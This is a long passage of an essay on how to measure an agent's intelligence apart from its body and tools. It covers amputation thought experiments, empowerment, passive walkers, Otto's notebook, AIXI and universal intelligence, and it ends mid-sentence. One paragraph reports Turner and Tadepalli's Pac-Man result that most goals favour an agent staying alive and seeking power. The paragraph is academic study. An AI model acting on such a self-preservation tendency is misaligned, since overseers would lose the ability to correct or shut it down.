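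The problem is worse for real bodies. Most random combinations of impulses down a spinal cord would presumably produce twitches, so any coordinated movement is an extremely rare result. When a chess player picks up a bishop, choosing from about thirty legal moves counts for about 5 bits, and guiding the hand to the piece probably counts for far more. The score would then mostly measure muscular control, which an amputation damages.

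### Where the agent ends

Setting the baseline also requires a boundary between the agent and its equipment. Altair objected that forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no clear edge and no list of outputs. For natural selection, the commenter suggested listing all the mutations that arose in a population over some period. The observer would then compare the population's reproductive fitness with the average fitness of imaginary populations that had kept a random subset of those mutations. She could also compare a genome with a random strand of DNA, or a whole animal with a random clump of matter. The commenter treated the choice between these comparisons as part of defining the agent.

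The choice of boundary changes an injured person's score. One respondent pointed out that paralysed people are protected from a lower score only if the damage is in their nerves or muscles. If the damage is in the brain, the person can no longer send the signals that would move the arm, but those signals still belong to the option set. The respondent considered it undesirable for the score to depend on where the cause of a disability lies.

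On the panel, suppose brain damage stops the agent from sending five of the ten commands, while its spinal cord and both arms still work. Random signals sent down the cord could still reach all ten switches, so the observer compares the agent with noise acting on all ten. The agent turns on five switches, leaves the others as they are, and averages 3.7 bits. An agent that is missing an arm and can reach only the same five switches scores 5 bits, even though the two agents behave identically and differ only in where they are injured.

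The original commenter was content with this. He had said only that the measure should not penalise disabilities unrelated to the signals leaving the brain, which he thought was the point of separating optimisation power from power in general.

That answer makes sense for brain damage that affects judgement, but much less sense for locked-in syndrome. In this condition a stroke, usually in the brainstem, leaves people conscious and able to think but unable to move much except their eyes. Because the injury is inside the brain, it lowers the person's measured intelligence, although thinking is largely unaffected. An observer could move the boundary inwards, to the point where the person has made a decision and the rest of the nervous system only has to carry it out. But nobody can identify that point in a brain as easily as the cable of a program in a box.

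### Counting limbs as a resource

Yudkowsky included the means of movement among the resources an agent uses, so his formula gives a different answer. The agent's random-signal score is 10 bits with two arms and 5 bits with one. That is 5 bits per arm in both cases, so its measured intelligence does not change if we divide by the number of arms.

The result depends on how the panel is laid out. Suppose the panel is narrow enough for one arm to reach nine of the switches. With two arms the agent scores 10 bits, or 5 per arm. After losing one arm it scores 9 bits, or 9 per arm, so its measured intelligence rises by 80%. In everyday life the second arm often adds less than the first, so many amputees would score higher on this formula than they did before the amputation.

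The opposite happens when a task needs both hands. Suppose a spring closes the panel's cover unless one hand holds it open while the other flips the switches. The agent still scores 5 bits per arm with two arms, but with one arm it can't turn on any switches, so it scores zero. An agent with no arms has no score, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero.

Ratios have this weakness in general, whether they divide by arms, time or computation. Hanson's production function avoids it by recording what the agent achieves with no arms, with one and with two, without assuming that each arm adds the same amount. An amputation moves the agent to a different point on the same curve. If intelligence is a property of the whole curve, premise 2 is false. But an observer who meets the agent after the accident sees only one point and has to infer how well the agent would have done with the missing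 arm.

The partial ordering, which ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well without using more of anything, also avoids calling the amputee less intelligent. Her former self got a better result but used an extra arm, so neither ranks above the other. The amputee averages 7.5 switches on, five through her own efforts and the rest by luck, which ranks her above a two-armed novice who averages six. But the ordering can't rank her against a two-armed novice who averages eight, even though he made mistakes and she made none.

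A commenter on Muehlhauser's draft argued that the problem was the list of resources itself. If the observer divides by everything an agent uses, AIs can't become more intelligent just by adding hardware, though being able to do so is arguably their greatest advantage over people. Bacteria might also turn out more intelligent than humans, since they accomplish far less but use far less too. The commenter proposed dividing only by external resources, such as a larger bank account, which affect the actions an agent can choose from, and not by internal ones, such as a larger brain, which affect which of those actions it chooses.

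### Giving both agents the same body

That distinction led the same commenter to redefine intelligence as an agent's optimisation power "when their set of available actions is held constant". Under this definition, someone who can solve a puzzle by bribing the person who administers it is no more intelligent than someone who has to work it out. The commenter added that, to be exact, the observer should also hold the agents' observations constant, so that a sighted person doesn't come out as more intelligent than a blind one.

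An afterthought in the comment corrected the wording. Strictly speaking, a poor person can take the same actions as a rich one, including telling a bank to pay out a million dollars, but the bank refuses, so the same action has a different result. Similarly, the one-armed agent can send ten commands, but five have no effect. The observer therefore has to hold constant what each action does, which means giving both agents the same body in the same situation.

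Yudkowsky's readers discussed a version of this question in 2008, after one of them compared the talking superintelligence with the heavily armed person. Someone answered by imagining two agents as two pieces of source code. If both have the same computers and tools, such as remotely operated robots, the stronger optimiser will get more done in less time or reach an outcome it ranks much higher. On this account, intelligence is the cleverness of the code, and power is the resources available to it. A clever agent can therefore sometimes beat a stupid one despite a severe handicap, but it will lose if the stupid one has powerful enough technology.

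The panel gives the right answer under this method. To compare the amputee with her former self, the observer imagines both with two arms or both with one. Each scores 10 bits with two arms and 5 with one, so the scores match in either body. Premise 2 is false for this measure because the observer never compares a two-armed performance with a one-armed one.

An engineer can do this in practice with programs, but with people an observer can usually only take equipment away, not add it. To compare the amputee with a two-armed rival, the observer can tie one of the rival's arms behind his back. Many written tests similarly limit the equipment needed. A multiple-choice paper requires eyes and one working finger, and a person who can't use a finger can dictate the answers. The more equipment the observer takes away, the more kinds of agent can take the same test, but the less of their behaviour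 it covers. A person and a beaver have so little equipment in common that a test using only what they share couldn't include building houses or dams.

Tying the rival's arm isn't quite fair either, because the amputee may have had years of practice with one arm. Suppose that with one arm each, she turns on all five reachable switches and he turns on three. Suppose also that with two arms each, he would turn on all ten and she, out of practice, would turn on eight. Which of them ranks higher depends on the body the observer chooses. Training them both for a long time in each body would help to distinguish lack of ability from lack of practice, but it would also change the minds the observer wanted to compare.

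The reader who wrote about losing both hands also asked whether a computer's power supply was an external resource and whether a person's hands were external to the brain. To test whether an AI was more intelligent than a human, the reader imagined giving it a human body, with a silicon brain that ran on glucose from the blood. Its brain would have to run on about 20 watts, as a human's does. The AI would have no network connection, and its eyes and ears would take in the same data as a person's.

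But a brain also keeps its body alive, so if the silicon brain failed to control breathing, the body would die and the AI would solve very few problems, however well it could reason. The reader saw little hope of assigning an intelligence number to any system whose performance depended so much on its context. The result also wouldn't help predict the future, since real computers have fast network connections and can draw more power. An AI might take ages to learn to write with a pen, but that would reveal little about what it could do with its usual equipment.

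Comparing two agents in a borrowed body reveals little about their power, but it may reveal something about their intelligence if the body suits both minds. An observer could have a machine handle breathing, for example. But she would have to decide which functions to take over and which to leave to the AI. This raises the boundary problem again, because it is unclear whether controlling one's lungs is a use of intelligence or part of one's equipment.

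### Scoring against the best attainable result

An observer can judge how well an agent uses the body it has, instead of moving it into another. The measure is how much it achieves of the best attainable result, which is the best outcome that any choice of outputs could produce with that body in that situation. The agent scores 10 bits with two arms and 5 with one, and each score is the best attainable with that body. It achieves 100% in both cases, so premise 2 is false here too. The prisoner who does everything his cell allows also gets 100%.

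For agents that make mistakes, the choice of scale matters. Suppose an agent gets 80% of the switches within reach right, which is eight of ten with two arms and four of five with one. It scores 4.2 of 10 possible bits with two arms and 2.4 of 5 with one, so losing an arm raises its share from 42% to 48%. Its accuracy is the same, but a larger share of the bits comes from the last few switches when the panel is large. Dividing the gain in utility over random signals by the largest possible gain is safer, because it gives 60% in both cases (3 / 5 with two arms and 1.5 / 2.5 with one).

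The shares match because the agent was equally accurate on both sides of the panel. If it had got all five left-hand switches right but only one of the five right-hand ones, its share with both arms would still have been 60%, but losing its right arm would have raised the share to 100% and losing its left arm would have lowered it to 20%. The injury changes the test by removing some of the problems, much as dropping a subject changes a pupil's average mark. The observer can avoid this by comparing the agent's results before and after the injury on only the five switches it could reach both times.

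A bigger drawback is that someone has to know the best attainable result. This is obvious on the panel, but nobody knows the best result White can force from the opening position in chess, or the best house a one-armed carpenter could build in a year with her tools. The observer can instead use the best performance so far by anyone with similar equipment, as Farrell did with firms. But few people may have similar equipment, and the share would again depend on who was in the sample.

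The method also gives full marks too easily when a body allows very little. If an agent can reach only one switch, it scores 100% as long as it can see whether the switch is on and flip it. If it can reach none, the best attainable result is whatever happens anyway. Deep Blue with no actuators therefore scores 100% if the score is simply a share of the best result, and so do the metal box and the tree. The formula based on gains over random signals gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined but at least not a perfect score.

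### Measuring what a body allows

To interpret a share, then, an observer also needs to know how much the agent's body and situation would allow a perfect mind to do. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what its own sensors detect later:

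empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A.

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions over a fixed period. S′ is what its sensors read afterwards. I(A; S′) is how much information this reading gives about the action, as in Touchette and Lloyd's limit. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the agent's actions, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent wants or how well it chooses.

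When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce and detect. The two-armed agent can put the panel into 1,024 arrangements, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment, and the one-armed agent can produce 32, which gives it 5 bits. An agent has no empowerment over the panel if it is paralysed, or if its arms work but it can't detect anything it does there. Unreliable movement also reduces empowerment. If each of the ten commands had an 11% chance of doing the opposite of what the agent intended, the two-armed agent's empowerment would fall to 5 bits, the same as if it had lost an arm.

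On the panel, empowerment equals the best attainable score in bits, but this isn't true in general. A safe with a million combinations can end up open or shut, so a locksmith with one try has 1 bit of empowerment over the door. Entering the right combination scores 20 bits against random tries, and dividing that score by empowerment gives 2,000%. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes a body can produce, but not how hard it is to find the action that produces a particular one.

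The AI researcher Alexander Turner instead defines power as the most an agent could achieve from its present situation, averaged over a wide range of possible goals. This average also describes the agent's body and situation, because the calculation assumes that the agent would pursue each goal perfectly.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either an apple or a cherry. For every assignment of utilities that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with the apple's or the cherry's gives two assignments that make survival the best. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, because it keeps more outcomes available. Suppose the utility of each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to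 1. The best of n outcomes is then worth n/(n + 1) on average, so going left is worth 1/2 and going right is worth 2/3.

The same formula applies to the panel if each final arrangement gets a random utility between 0 and 1:

| Switches within reach | Empowerment | Average attainable value | Chance that random signals get full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 0.999 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 5 | 5 bits | 0.970 | 1 in 32 |
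| 1 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 1 in 2 |
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 | certain |

Losing an arm halves the agent's empowerment but reduces its average attainable value by only 3%, because the best of 32 random arrangements is nearly as good as the best of 1,024. The 3% figure depends on the range of goals. If each goal instead specifies a position for every switch, and each match scores one point, the two-armed agent can always get ten points and the one-armed agent averages 7.5, a loss of 25%. Facts about the agent's body don't determine which range of goals is right.

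Both measures describe what the agent lost in the accident, not its intelligence. They do help with the problem of full marks, because they show how strongly a perfect score indicates skill. An agent with two arms has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting full marks by sending random signals, and an agent with one arm has a 1 in 32 chance. A score of 100% is therefore weaker evidence of skill after the accident than before it.

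The observer can make up for the weaker evidence by testing the amputee on more panels. Full marks on two panels with five switches in reach on each are as unlikely by chance as full marks on one panel with ten. With only one switch in reach, equally strong evidence would take ten panels. An agent that can reach no switches gets full marks by default. No number of panels would therefore distinguish Deep Blue from the metal box until someone connected the printer.

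## When the body or a tool does part of the thinking

One can also answer the amputation objection by accepting that some people become less intelligent when they lose part of their body, or even a tool. The replies that correct for the missing arm all treat the arm as equipment, but someone who counts on her fingers uses her hands to think as well as to act. If some of an agent's thinking happens outside its brain, an observer who draws the agent's boundary at the brain will mistake part of its intelligence for equipment.

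### Walking without a controller

Walking robots usually need a lot of computation. Honda's humanoid Asimo, for example, used an onboard computer to monitor and adjust the angle of every joint. But since at least 1888, inventors have made toys that walk down a gentle ramp with no motor, sensor or computer. The toys are made of rigid parts joined by free hinges. One leg swings forward like a pendulum while the other supports the weight, then the swinging foot lands and the legs swap roles. The toy loses some energy at each landing and regains it by moving downhill.

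In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer began studying these passive walkers and built one with knees, whose gait looked surprisingly human from the side. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) described a version that balanced on two legs instead of McGeer's four. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) described adding small motors so that such machines could walk on level ground.

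Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy a walker uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance travelled. For a person, it is about 0.2.

| Walker | Control | Cost of transport | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive walker | None | 0.03 to 0.2 (the slope of the ramp) | Walks downhill |
| Cornell robot | 68 lines of code | 0.2 | Walks forward |
| MIT robot | A program that learns, on a 700 MHz processor | 10.5 | Starts, stops, steers, walks backwards |
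| Asimo | Every joint at all times | 3.2 | Turns, climbs stairs, avoids obstacles |

The Cornell robot's processor receives only about 20 bits of information from its sensors per step. Collins, Ruina and colleagues explain in *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005) that the program doesn't control the robot's speed or the path of its legs, which follow from the mechanical design and a push from the ankle. The MIT robot uses so much energy for its weight and the distance it walks partly because it carries a powerful computer on a light, slow body.

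In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard concluded from machines like these that a body with the right shape and materials does part of a controller's work, so the controller can be simpler. A soft fingertip moulds itself to a glass, while a hard one would need more precise instructions about where and how firmly to press. On their view, intelligent behaviour comes from the brain, body and surroundings together, so someone who studies only the brain will credit it with work done by the body and surroundings.

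Roboticists call the body's contribution morphological computation. Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, define it as processes in the body or environment that the brain would otherwise have to carry out. Whether these processes count as computation is open to dispute, as the title of *The body is not there to compute* (2025) shows. Nobody thinks a falling stone calculates its path, even though working out that path takes some calculation. Measuring efficiency doesn't require settling this, because the swing of a leg reduces what the controller has to do whatever we call it.

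### Who gets credit for a good body

If a measure of efficiency counts computation but not the body, a better-shaped body makes the same controller look more efficient. The MIT robot is an extreme example. Before its program had learned anything, it sent the ankles a command of zero whatever the sensors detected. The robot still walked steadily down a ramp, though it ran out of energy on level ground. The same program would have achieved nothing in a body that needed constant balancing. Dividing the result by the computation used would give a passive walker, which does no computation, an infinite score. *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) rejects using the controller's computation to measure the body's contribution for much the same reason.

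Dividing by computation made a controller look more efficient when the body helped, but comparing it with random controllers makes it look less impressive, because more of them would also work. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) proposes measuring how much a robot's design increases the range of controller settings that work well. Suppose a controller has 20 on/off settings, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations makes a clumsy robot walk. In a better-shaped robot, 65,536 of them do. One combination in 16 then works, so finding a working one scores 4 bits instead of 20, and the observer can credit the other 16 bits to the body.

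The figure of 16 bits depends on which clumsy robot she chose for comparison. It may also change from moment to moment, since Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues found that the amount of morphological computation depends on what the body is doing and what state it is in.

Much of the credit for a passive walker belongs to its designers. The Cornell team tried feet of various shapes and stiffnesses, and only one design walked successfully. The robot's 68 lines of code are therefore less remarkable if we count the work that went into making it. Even when best tuned, the robot walked successfully in only about 30% of attempts. *Control based on passive dynamic walking* (Bhounsule, 2017) concludes that robots of this kind save energy but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility. Their limited versatility lowers their intelligence under Yudkowsky's definition, which requires an agent to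 work across domains. Using a body well may also require a fairly complex controller, a limit stated in the title of *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022).

The same reasoning applies to the carpenter. When she uses a chisel, her elastic tendons absorb small shocks, so her brain doesn't have to correct for each one. With a rigid artificial arm, her brain would have to do more work to make the same cut. If we measured intelligence by dividing her results by the work her brain does, she would then count as less intelligent, though her brain would be as capable as before. Listing the tendons as a resource would avoid this, but the observer would then need an exchange rate between tendons and brain activity.

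### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) make a similar argument about tools in *The extended mind*. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in place. If an implant in the brain turned the shape, we would count that as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that we should count the button too, because the only remaining difference is that it is outside the skull.

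Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

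Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook, but not every reference book, as part of its user's mind. The notebook qualifies because Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them automatically. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it at some point. Clark and Chalmers are less sure about this last condition, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing.

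"The Extended Mind" considers the objection that real thinking relies only on what a person can take anywhere, while a notebook is easy to lose. It answers that the connection between the person and the notebook only has to be reliable. Inga, who uses her own memory instead of a notebook, loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk, but she still has beliefs.

The main objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a tool can affect someone's thinking, and be affected by it, without being part of it. The heat of a workshop affects how much a carpenter sweats, but the workshop isn't part of her sweating. Adams and Aizawa also thought that thinking requires states with a meaning of their own, whereas ink marks mean something only because people agree on how to read them. The philosopher Brie Gertler finds the claim about beliefs more contentious than the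 claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of someone's processing system.

The workshop point shows that interaction isn't enough. But Clark and Chalmers rely on what the notebook does for Otto, so a critic needs to find something important that Inga's memory does and the notebook doesn't. One candidate is connecting facts without a prompt. If Inga hears on the radio that 53rd Street is closed, she may immediately realise she can't get to the museum. Otto won't make the connection unless he happens to open the notebook. This difference matters for intelligence because solving a problem often depends on remembering a fact that nobody mentioned.

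If we measure people by the share of the best attainable result they achieve, taking away Otto's notebook is more like damaging his brain than removing his hand. Suppose he knows only that the museum is on one of 64 streets, and has time to try one. With the notebook he always chooses correctly, which scores 6 bits against a random choice. Without it he succeeds once in 64 times and averages 0.09 bits. He can still walk to any of the streets, so the best attainable result hasn't changed, and his share of it falls from 100% to under 2%. An amputee who does everything her remaining arm allows still gets 100%.

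But a tourist who loses a street map suffers the same fall, and hardly anyone would say the map was part of her mind. An observer could avoid penalising her by comparing her only with other people who have no map, and could make the same allowance for Otto, or for Inga if her memory failed. The criteria for the notebook could help decide who should get this allowance, since Otto has organised his life around the notebook, while the tourist consulted the map once.

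Yudkowsky's definition treats the two losses alike for a different reason. It counts memory as a resource, wherever the agent keeps it, so both Otto and Inga could lose many facts without becoming less intelligent. The case of Henry Molaison supports distinguishing memory from intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories, but his measured IQ was 112, compared with 104 before. Losing the notebook therefore seems closer to amnesia than to losing a hand, and amnesia needn't reduce intelligence. But if the notebook also contained Otto's methods for making and checking plans, losing it would make him worse at solving problems even if somebody told him all the facts.

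### Source code and the machine that runs it

Comparing two programs on the same computer seems to avoid questions about bodies, but a program does nothing until a machine runs it. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that for this reason we can't make objective claims about the intelligence of software alone. Let f1 be a program, f2 the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f3 the body and surroundings in which that behaviour has its effects. The result is

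performance = f3(f2(f1)).

The program affects the world only through f2(f1), so the same string of symbols could play chess on one machine and produce gibberish on another. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind acting through a hardware body "computational dualism", after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives more weight to those that can be written as shorter programs. A program's length depends on the machine it is written for. This matters little when the task is only to predict a sequence, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

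The choice of machine can matter much more when the agent also acts. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI predict permanent ruin if it departs from some arbitrary routine. AIXI then never tries anything else, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the prediction. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on a choice of machine, and AIXI gets the top score only if it uses the same machine as the measure.

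Bennett's alternative starts with a vocabulary, the finite list of facts about the world that a particular body or computer can represent. A statement is a set of those facts that can all be true together, and a policy is a statement that limits how the agent may respond. Suppose an agent has to press a button when a lamp is red and wait when it is green. If its vocabulary contains only "red", "green", "press" and "wait", no single statement covers both cases. Adding the fact "the action matches the colour" gives the agent a correct policy. The vocabulary therefore limits what the agent can learn, however good its learning method is.

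When several policies fit the examples an agent has seen, Bennett recommends the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least. He measures weakness by counting the statements that contain the policy:

weakness(π) = |E(π)|, where E(π) is the set of statements that include everything in π.

If all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to work on a wider task. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples in this way, and argues that its upper limit depends on both the policy and the vocabulary.

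Even if performance depends on the machine, an observer can still compare programs by keeping f2 and f3 fixed and changing only f1, much as she can give two agents the same body. If one program does better on every machine that can run both, she can call it better without naming a machine. Otherwise, the intelligence of source code is still meaningful, but relative to a machine.

Engineers also design ordinary computers to interpret a given programming language in the same way. A program that works on one will usually behave the same on another, apart from speed and memory use, so f2 varies far less in practice than in Leike and Hutter's proof. Bennett's argument is stronger for brains, because nobody can copy a brain's program onto another machine. His own measure also depends on a choice, since it assumes that every task is equally likely. An observer who expected some tasks more often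 than others might prefer a different policy.

### People who never had arms

If people think partly with their arms, people born without arms might think differently about what arms do. Several theories of perception predict this. They propose that we understand other people's movements by unconsciously imitating them, and someone born without arms can't imitate arm movements.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested the prediction on five people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. Across eight experiments, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms, though individuals varied somewhat.

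The same researchers later found reason to qualify this conclusion. For *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people and compared all eight with 27 controls of similar age. In one experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 arm actions, such as playing the guitar, in clips that lengthened in steps until they recognised the action. The people without typical arms showed no sign of a disadvantage, needing a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7 for the controls.

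In another experiment, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots marking the joints. Participants tried to name 20 arm actions and 20 actions that people can recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards. The median scores, leaving out the one participant who also lacked legs, were:

| Group | Arm actions recognised | Other actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
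| 27 controls | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The participant without arms or legs did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all the arm actions from the dot displays when an actor mimed them in full view. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that imitation helps when an action is hard to recognise, perhaps by keeping the movement in memory for longer. The sample was only eight people, and one of them had fully working hands close to the shoulders. Still, the results fit the moderate view that having arms helps with some difficult judgements about arm movements but isn't necessary for ordinary ones.

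### Losing the learning as well as the limb

A person born without an arm lacks both a means of acting and what she would have learned by using it. A person who loses an arm as an adult has already learned those things, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of missing the arm from the effect of missing the learning. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than amputees or people with two hands. Since the amputees were also missing a hand, its absence can't fully explain the difference.

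Never having learned to use one hand can also affect the other. In *Maturation and experience in action representation* (2015), people born without one hand were slower and less accurate than controls at judging how they would grip an object, whichever hand they imagined using. Getting an artificial arm early does not always make up for the lost learning. *Early life experience sets hard limits on motor learning* reports that people born without a limb reached less precisely with an artificial arm than amputees did, even though they had started using one in early childhood. The amputees did as well with theirs as two-handed people did with their weaker arm.

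These differences are in judging and controlling hands, and they show that a body affects what a mind learns. Giving a new arm to a person born without one would therefore not make her the person she would have been with two. But the differences don't show lower intelligence in general, just as a sailor's skill at judging the wind doesn't make him more intelligent than a farmer.

### Injuries to the spine and the brain

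Spinal cord injury looks like a better test, because it can take away control of most of the body while leaving the brain intact. But people with spinal injuries often do worse on tests of thinking. In *Spinal cord injury is associated with reduced cognitive capacity to self-regulate*, Myles, Sandalic and colleagues (2026) compared 40 recently injured adults with 32 uninjured people and found that the injured group had poorer executive function, which includes planning and adapting to new situations. *The Sir Ludwig Guttmann lecture 2023* cites an estimate that a year after the injury, the odds of cognitive impairment are about 18 times those of an uninjured person.

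Other studies are less consistent. *Research progress of intestinal microbiota on cognitive dysfunction after spinal cord injury* cites a review of 70 studies, 38 of which reported impairment in at least one area.

A fall or car crash that breaks someone's back can also injure the brain. *Improving the rehabilitation of individuals admitted to England's National Spinal Injuries Centre* reports recorded brain injury in 21.5% of one sample of spinal patients and 13.6% of another. *SCREENING AND OUTCOMES OF CO-OCCURRING TRAUMATIC BRAIN INJURY*, a review, describes a 1997 study in which Dowler and colleagues tested 91 people an average of 17 years after their spinal injuries, along with 75 healthy volunteers. They sorted the injured people into six groups by their results. Two groups had normal cognitive function, and most of the people in them had no brain injury. The researchers attributed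 problems in at least two of the other groups to brain injury.

That suggests many people can lose the use of much of their body and still think normally. Brain injury may not explain every poor score, because people with spinal injuries may also be in pain or taking drugs that slow them down. Scans have also shown less grey matter in several brain areas after spinal injury. The loss of movement might contribute to that change, in which case losing a means of acting would eventually damage the brain.

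Similarly, a low cognitive score after a leg amputation may reflect the disease that led to it. According to *Self-care dependency assessment of person with lower limb amputation*, more than 80% of leg amputations result from diabetes or diseased arteries, which can also affect the brain. *Association of cognitive impairment and peripheral artery disease (PAD)* (Cheshire, Messeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of the link between diseased leg arteries and poor cognition. People who have lost an arm would make a better comparison because, as *Autobiographical Memory and Psychological Distress in a Sample of Upper-Limb Amputees* notes, they are more likely to have been young and healthy and to have lost it in an accident. But they also have high rates of depression and post-traumatic stress, which can affect concentration.

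Better studies could separate these causes. They could also test the factual part of the claim that losing a limb doesn't make someone less intelligent, by checking whether amputees reason as well as before on tasks that don't require the limb. But whether the tasks should leave the limb out isn't something more data could settle. Dowler's team used tests that needed little use of the hands, because they wanted to measure cognition and regarded hand movements as a source of error. Someone who thought hands were part of a person's thinking would let people count on their fingers and write notes, and would treat any fall in their scores as a real loss of intelligence. Both sides could accept the same data. A doctor checking for brain injury would want the first kind of test, but a patient deciding whether to return to work as an accountant might learn more from the second.

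## Comparing agents that have different goals and work in different domains

A doctor can compare an injured patient with other people, who want roughly the same things and face roughly the same tasks, but a beaver and a chess program share neither goals nor tasks. Deep Blue is better at chess and the beaver is better at building dams, so if an observer scored them on only one of these tasks, the choice of task would decide which came out far ahead. Yudkowsky's definition requires optimisation across domains, and *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, explains general intelligence in the same words. To score agents by this definition, an observer needs a set of tasks, a weight for each task, and a way to compare agents that want different things.

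### Why the tasks need weights

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every search method gets the same average score if a comparison includes every possible task and counts them all equally.

Suppose three boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a coin or is empty. A program may open two boxes, one after the other, and keeps any coins it finds. A program called Near opens the left-hand box first. If it finds a coin there, it opens the middle box, and otherwise it opens the right-hand one. Far does the reverse. Fixed opens the left and middle boxes whatever it finds. With 1 for a coin and 0 for an empty box, there are eight possible rows:

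| Row | Coins found by Near | Far | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Any other program that never opens the same box twice would also total 8, because across all eight rows, finding a coin in one box gives no information about what the others hold.

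The general theorem covers any finite set of places to search and any finite set of values those places could have. Let f be a problem, meaning one way of giving each place a value, and let d be a list of the values a method finds in its first m trials. Then for any two methods a and b,

the sum of P(d | f, m, a) over all problems f = the sum of P(d | f, m, b) over all problems f.

Across all problems, then, both methods produce each possible list of results equally often, so any score calculated from those lists has the same average for both. This holds even if one method searches at random, or moves downhill when the goal is to find a peak. The theorem counts only trials of new places, so a program that forgets where it has looked can still do worse. It also doesn't account for how long each trial takes.

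The tie disappears once some problems count for more than others. If coins usually lie together and the last two rows in the table never occur, Near finds 7 coins, Fixed 6 and Far 5. Wolpert and Macready describe a method's performance as how well it aligns with the weights on the problems. They add that a pattern in the problems helps in choosing a method only if someone knows what the pattern is and builds it in, because methods also tie on average across all the patterns the problems could follow.

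The theorem doesn't make general intelligence impossible, since nobody meets all possible problems equally often. But the observer still has to choose how much weight to give each problem. Weighting them all equally is also a choice, and under that choice no search method is better than any other.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's measure, from *Universal Intelligence*, deals with differences in goals by giving every agent the same goal, which is to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward. One environment might reward winning at chess, and another might reward finding the way out of a maze. The measure gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

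The agent, written π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action from a fixed list. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent collects in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves the environment's weight in the sum.

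Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence (Occam's razor). In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note, but the stranger will, without warning, shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. By then an intelligent player will be saying yes every time, while a dim player who has noticed no pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward the intelligent player on average, which requires giving games with a simple rule more weight than games with a hidden exception.

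For the boxes, suppose the reference machine needs 3 bits to describe a row that never changes (000 or 111), 4 bits for one that changes once, such as 011, and 5 bits for 010 or 101. The weights are then 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. If each coin pays a reward of 0.5, Near scores

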